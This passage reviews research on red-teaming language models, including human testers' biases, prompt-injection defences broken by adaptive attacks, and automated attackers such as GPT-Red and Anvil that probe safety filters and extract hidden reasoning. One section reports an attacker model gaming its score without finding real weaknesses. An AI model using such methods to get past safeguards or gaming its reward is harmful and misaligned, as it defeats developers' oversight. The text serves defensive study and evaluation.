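The wording of instructions matters more when they are a person's only contribution. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then made nine versions of the instructions from each of five real exercises for human testers, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions, refined them with PAIR and sent them to five open models, which produced 20,812 usable results.

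| Property of the instructions | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Harm described broadly, more narrowly or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of the harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of examples looks large, but the researchers didn't add or remove them as part of the experiment. If one version of a text had examples, all nine did, so the comparison is between five texts, however many attacks each one produced. Any other difference between those texts could explain the result. The same applies to definitions.

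Feffer and colleagues controlled how detailed the instructions were. Detail had a small average effect because its effect differed between harms. The most specific instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm (22.7%) and the lowest for harm to people's autonomy (15.3%). Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

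The study had no human testers, so people might respond to the same instructions differently. Even so, a success rate is hard to interpret without the instructions used. If the museum tells the helper only to obtain the discount word, a test with no successes doesn't show whether the assistant gives out visitors' booking details. The museum should therefore report the instructions with the results.

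### How suggestions and scores influence people

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first option or number that one sees. A study by Bartolo and colleagues provides good evidence that suggestions steer people, though it wasn't designed to measure anchoring. In some of its set-ups, workers wrote ordinary questions; they weren't asked to fool the model and got no bonus for doing so. When the helper showed its most probable suggestions first, 0.62% of the finished questions fooled the model, almost the same as with no suggestions. When it showed the hardest suggestions first, 4.02% did.

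The researchers randomly assigned workers to the two groups, and both groups had the same task and the same helper. The order of the suggestions therefore probably caused the sixfold difference.

The influence was useful in that case, but it could also narrow a search. If all ten of the helper's suggestions concern the checkout page, J. Moss will probably choose one about it. But people don't always follow suggestions so closely. Several practitioners in the *PersonaTeaming* study used them to escape repetitive ideas, and one compared this to brainstorming cocktails with an AI. Another read a suggestion about technical skill and wrote a prompt about professional urgency instead.

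People also overlook evidence against their own theories. When two AdaTest++ participants suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic, they ignored the questions it answered correctly. Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If Moss suspects that the assistant trusts anyone who claims to work at the museum, Moss also needs to try the same request without the claim. Otherwise, repeated successes can't show that the claim made a difference.

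People may also change what they count as a failure as they see more outputs. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) discusses earlier research on this "criteria drift" and presents a system that suggests test inputs, asks the person to explain each failure, and generates similar cases to check whether the explanation holds more widely. In a controlled study, the 16 participants built larger test sets and wrote more precise rules with this system than with a simpler tool.

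Some changes to an interface may reduce these problems:

- Hide the scores until the person has made a first choice, then let them change it. The provenance record can keep both choices, which would show how often the scores change people's minds.
- Shuffle the shortlist and add one or two candidates from outside it.
- Ask for the person's own idea before showing any suggestions.
- Offer a "Not sure" label and return to those cases at the end. The AdaTest++ participants who tested the question-answering bot used it about six times each in half an hour.

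None of these studies isolated the effect of hiding scores, so the first idea is a reasonable guess. It also has a drawback, because much of AdaTest's speed comes from showing people the most likely failures first. As a compromise, the software could use the scores to make a shortlist, then hide them while the person chooses. The museum could try this on half its rounds and compare the results.

Hiding information from people is already common in these experiments. Bartolo and colleagues didn't tell workers how the software ordered its suggestions, and Ziegler and colleagues didn't tell contractors which classifier they were attacking. But Ziegler's contractors saw the classifier's score change as they typed, and could submit a passage as soon as it fell below a fixed limit. That may have encouraged them to stop at a borderline case.

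### Fatigue and exposure to harmful text

There is less evidence about fatigue. Ziegler's contractors found the work much more frustrating without the tool, when a success against the stronger classifier took 44 minutes. One *PersonaTeaming* participant felt that a structured process made it less tiring to think of changes. But these are impressions, and the *PersonaTeaming* sessions ran in a fixed order, so the effects of fatigue can't be separated from those of practice. A tester could measure fatigue by showing some candidates again late in a session and checking whether the person makes the same decisions about them.

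Automation reduces the number of harmful prompts that people have to write, but someone still has to read the replies. Feffer and colleagues used a model as the judge but still read descriptions of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. They argue that reviewing automated tests exposes people to harmful content much as writing attacks by hand does.

Writing about invented characters may give testers some distance from the material. Ten of the 11 *PersonaTeaming* participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves, but they were more reluctant to make prompts harmful when writing as "I". One said that the first person "felt too close and I kept pulling back," while writing about an invented character felt more like an experiment. Invented characters may be less realistic, however, since participants gave them special skills, such as those of a spy, but based their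 own personas on hobbies and backgrounds.

The researchers warned participants about distressing content in advance and let them pause or stop at any time. A team that does this work every day could also limit session length, show the judge's category before the full reply, and let reviewers opt out of certain subjects. Showing the category early suits the first round of sorting better than the final check, because whoever confirms a finding has to read the whole reply. The museum's staff face little risk of distress, but a developer testing for advice on self-harm should plan these measures before the first run.

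## Whether human choice still improves the results

J. Moss's time costs the museum more than the helper's tokens do, so the museum should know what it gets in return. The argument for having a person choose among the helper's candidates has three premises:

- People find attacks that models miss.
- People are better than models at judging whether a prompt is realistic and how serious a success would be.
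- Choosing among candidates is a good use of their time.

The argument also assumes that someone who can invent an attack a model would miss can pick the best of ten prompts a model wrote, which is a different skill.

In 2024 the claim about missed attacks was easy to defend. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which announced Beutel and colleagues' method, described automated red teamers that often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Since then, three large studies have compared people with automated systems.

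### The 2025 contest

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them.

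One of their attacks was a search program much like Rainbow Teaming, except that a critic model scored each result from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per test case. The table compares this program with a fixed attack on 80 prompt-injection cases. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where it was a specially trained version of Llama 3.3.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search program |
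|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injected instruction | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 5% | 96% |

The researchers also held a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text if it failed. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. Between them, they beat all 40 challenges.

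Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, but these were probably based on far fewer ideas. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of a prompt that already worked.

The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 20 of them (69%). But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the program ran only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help it a lot, because its results vary widely. If each new run had a 20% chance of success in each of the nine scenarios the program failed, 20 runs would probably be enough for it to succeed in all or nearly all of them.

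Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse. A crowd beat a single run of the program, but one skilled person did only about as well as it. The researchers concluded that, "at least for now", human experts were still a valuable complement to automated attacks.

### GPT-Red

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a result that strongly favored automation. It trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train against one another. In each round, the software picks a task, such as searching a user's email, and one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text. GPT-Red receives a goal, tries draft attacks on the defender and submits a final version. It gets a reward if the attack works and automatic checks find that it follows the scenario's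 rules. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

Training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow kind of attack. Facing many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness.

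In OpenAI's copy of the prompt-injection contest with 464 participants, GPT-Red's success rate was 84%, compared with 13% for people. Training explains only part of that gap, and a large part came from being able to test many drafts quickly. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target, though not as well as GPT-Red.

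The human figure also appears to be an average over attacks stored from the original contest. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, which is far more favourable to people. The 100% and 13% figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the targets also differed.

OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. GPT-Red can also find new kinds of attack. An early version found one that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that a separate team of researchers came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, though OpenAI maintains that its model was first.

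GPT-Red has clearer weaknesses in areas where it had less training. MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy, or at using images. People still find attacks that it misses.

### Anvil

Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company aimed to match or exceed the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal covered the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

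In October Anthropic announced that it had tested its automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of filter, for a total of 24 pairings. The system found a more severe failure than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty.

The 24 pairings reuse the same eight questions, so they are closer to eight independent tests than to 24. Even so, a system only as good as the best submissions would beat them on all eight about one time in 256.

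Anthropic published more details in November and named the system Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 智东西, reports that Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each of which adapts its messages to the target's replies. Researchers can give it starting strategies. Anthropic also compared it with outside experts on cybersecurity tasks and on attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning.

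| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological questions, 24 pairings | More severe failure in none | More severe failure in 23 |
| Cybersecurity tasks, 24 combinations of task and model | 2 valid breaks in 22 attempted | 24 valid breaks |
| Requests before the first substantial leak of hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

The last row gives Anvil a 235-fold advantage, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single first success on each side. If every request had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage would run from about 6 to 9,000. The worst leaks the two sides found were similar, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and the number of tasks it covered.

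Anvil may also have had better tools. Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the filter's scores, and with a similar budget it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with Anvil's 118. If the outside testers couldn't see those scores either, some of Anvil's lead over them came from its access to the scores.

When researchers left the attacking model's own safeguards on, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil sessions, 85% at the first request. Outside testers with ordinary access may therefore still need people to write the prompts.

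### Strategies that only people found

Anthropic's researchers also compared the ideas behind the attacks. They sampled both sides' records, had Claude describe the approaches, and sorted the approaches into 54 groups.

| Found by | Groups | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People therefore used 48 of the 54 groups and Anvil used 36. Anvil did much better on severity, but people had a wider range of ideas. This weakens the claim that Anvil matched the bounty's participants collectively, because comparing it with the best submission on each question doesn't measure range. Anthropic did consider the overall results, since its stated test was whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", but the company made that judgement itself.

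The 18 strategies that only people found may have scored low because the ideas were weak, or because people carried them out less well than Anvil would have. When people and Anvil used the same strategy, Anvil usually did better, so some of the 18 might work much better if Anvil tried them. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil those strategies and measuring how the scores change.

The counts are approximate. A strategy missing from one side's sample may appear elsewhere in its records, and Claude might have sorted the same attacks into 40 groups or 70. The 18 groups also came from many testers, so they support collecting ideas from many people more than they support having one person choose among a helper's prompts.

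A controlled experiment on a different task gives some reason to doubt that human ideas help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. Giving the agents ideas from experienced researchers didn't improve the results. But the agents had benchmark scores to guide them and received the ideas only at the start. A person who responds to what happens during a red-teaming run might add more.

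### Judging realism and severity

The evidence that automated judging needs human checks is better. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people agreed with only 22% of a judge's flags, and the newer systems make similar mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests, the target had instructions never to use emojis or other symbols. The helper asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, which a person would have seen at once wasn't a real failure.

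Training a helper on a score rewards it for finding such loopholes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to raise its score without revealing anything useful about the defence. For this reason, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. They also used human judges to settle appeals in the contest because the automatic scoring sometimes failed.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity test, outside experts reported breaking the safeguards in 11 of the 22 combinations they tried. 智东西 reports that Anthropic examined the records and excluded nine of the 11 because a less protected model had helped write or run the attack code. Anthropic counted a break only if the protected model completed every step itself.

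That is a sensible rule for measuring the target's safeguards. But a real attacker can use several models, so the nine excluded cases may still matter when estimating how much harm an attacker could do. Software can apply either rule once it has the records, but people have to decide which one suits the purpose of the test.

Most of this evidence concerns the review of finished attempts. When Moss chooses a candidate, the assistant hasn't replied yet, so Moss can judge whether a visitor would write the prompt but can only guess how serious the result will be. Software can also help judge realism. In OpenAI's training, for example, it rejected jailbreak attempts that didn't resemble plausible conversations. A general filter wouldn't catch prompts that rely on attachments, which the museum's website doesn't accept, but Moss could state that limit once in the helper's instructions instead of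 rejecting such prompts every time.

### Whether choosing is worth the time

Experts now find few jailbreaks for the hours they spend. In one of Anthropic's bounties, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a separate cybersecurity exercise, two expert teams spent more than 225 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across tasks on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. These people had to find the attacks themselves, so the figures don't show what someone could achieve in an hour of choosing among a helper model's prompts.

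People can't choose every message in a large automated test. On the hardest cybersecurity benchmark, Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages per task. Someone who spent 20 seconds approving each one would need more than 15 hours for a single task.

Choosing a general approach would take much less time. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a person could suggest a new direction at that point. But starting several new automated runs might work just as well.

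Software can also make some of these choices from past results. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from the library cut the time to evaluate a new filter from about a day to three hours, and versions of the filter still ranked in the same order. Anvil needed 2,631 requests before half its sessions produced a substantial leak of hidden reasoning with an early filter on Opus 5.5, and 9,003 with the current filter.

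The library contains only strategies that have already worked, so a filter could do well against them and still fail against a new one. A person or another automated search has to keep adding to the library.

For the museum, choosing is quick enough to be practical. If Moss makes nine choices during a run of 90 attempts, at two minutes each, the choices take 18 minutes. In the same time, Moss could read 18 flagged replies or write several new seeds. The museum would need to know which of these three uses of Moss's time finds the most real weaknesses.

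### Why the contests don't settle the question

In all three comparisons, people and the automated system looked for attacks separately. None tested a person choosing among the system's candidates. The comparisons therefore show whether people or machines do better on their own, but the museum wants to know whether the helper does better with Moss than without.

A person who loses to Anvil might still notice a promising prompt that Anvil would have dropped, and someone who writes excellent attacks might choose badly from a list. The two sides also had different tools, numbers of attempts and amounts of computation. On the human side, at least some of the cybersecurity experts had other models write code for them.

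In *PersonaTeaming* and the earlier studies of suggestions, people worked with a helper. But these studies mainly compared them with people who used other tools or worked without suggestions, and none included an otherwise identical run in which software made the choices.

### A direct test

A direct test would use the same helper, target, goals, seeds, judge and number of attempts throughout, and change only who chooses. In each round the helper would write ten candidates, and one would go to the target. Researchers would randomly assign each run to one of four conditions:

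| Who chooses | What the condition shows |
|---|---|
| Software, by predicted score | How well the usual automatic method works |
| Chance | Whether choosing matters at all |
| A person | Whether human choice adds anything |
| A model that follows criteria the person wrote beforehand | Whether the person has to be there for each choice |

The person shouldn't edit the candidates, because an edit adds a new idea as well as a choice. Researchers could test editing separately.

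Other people, who don't know which condition produced each result, should confirm the successes, rate their severity and group those that expose the same weakness. The researchers could then compare the number of distinct weaknesses found per run and per hour of human work. The hours should include time spent reading candidates and checking results.

Each run counts as one result, as Kaur argued. Suppose software finds a serious weakness in 40% of runs. The researchers would need about 170 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 40 for an improvement to 70%. Using the same goals and seeds in every condition should reduce the number of runs needed.

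At 18 minutes per run, 170 runs would take 51 hours of choosing, less than a quarter of the time the two cybersecurity teams spent. Several people should share the work so that the result doesn't depend on one person's skill.

The museum could run a smaller test by sending Moss's choice, the software's choice and a random candidate ten times each in every round. This would show which method of choosing finds prompts that work immediately. It would not measure the value of a prompt that fails but gets a useful reply, as candidate 3 did when the assistant mentioned the last checkout page.

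### Where people should work

One view is that people should now set the goals and review the findings, and leave the search itself to software. OpenAI's test on a vending machine in its office worked much like this. Researchers gave GPT-Red three goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, and a simulation in which to develop its attacks. GPT-Red then achieved all three goals on the live system.

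This division of work may become more attractive as models improve, since Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger version of Claude. People would still need to take part in review. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), a project inspired by Anvil, recommends both human and AI review to catch systems that score better on safety without becoming safer.

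The opposing view is that people still have strategies that models lack, so removing people from the search would leave some weaknesses undiscovered. The 18 strategy groups that only people used and GPT-Red's difficulties with conversations both support this view. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that human expertise will remain very important, and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

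Supporters of automation can reply that people don't have to be present during a run to contribute a strategy. OpenAI already gives attacks devised by people to GPT-Red and asks it to find variations, and the model responds well to examples and general guidance. On the current evidence, supplying these looks like a better use of an expert's time than approving individual prompts, at least for a developer with a strong helper model.

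But people can supply in advance only the ideas they already have. Until the assistant mentioned the last checkout page, Moss couldn't have told the helper to ask about it. If the helper reliably notices such clues, Moss can wait until the run ends. Otherwise, a few minutes of Moss's attention during the run could help more than another hundred attempts.
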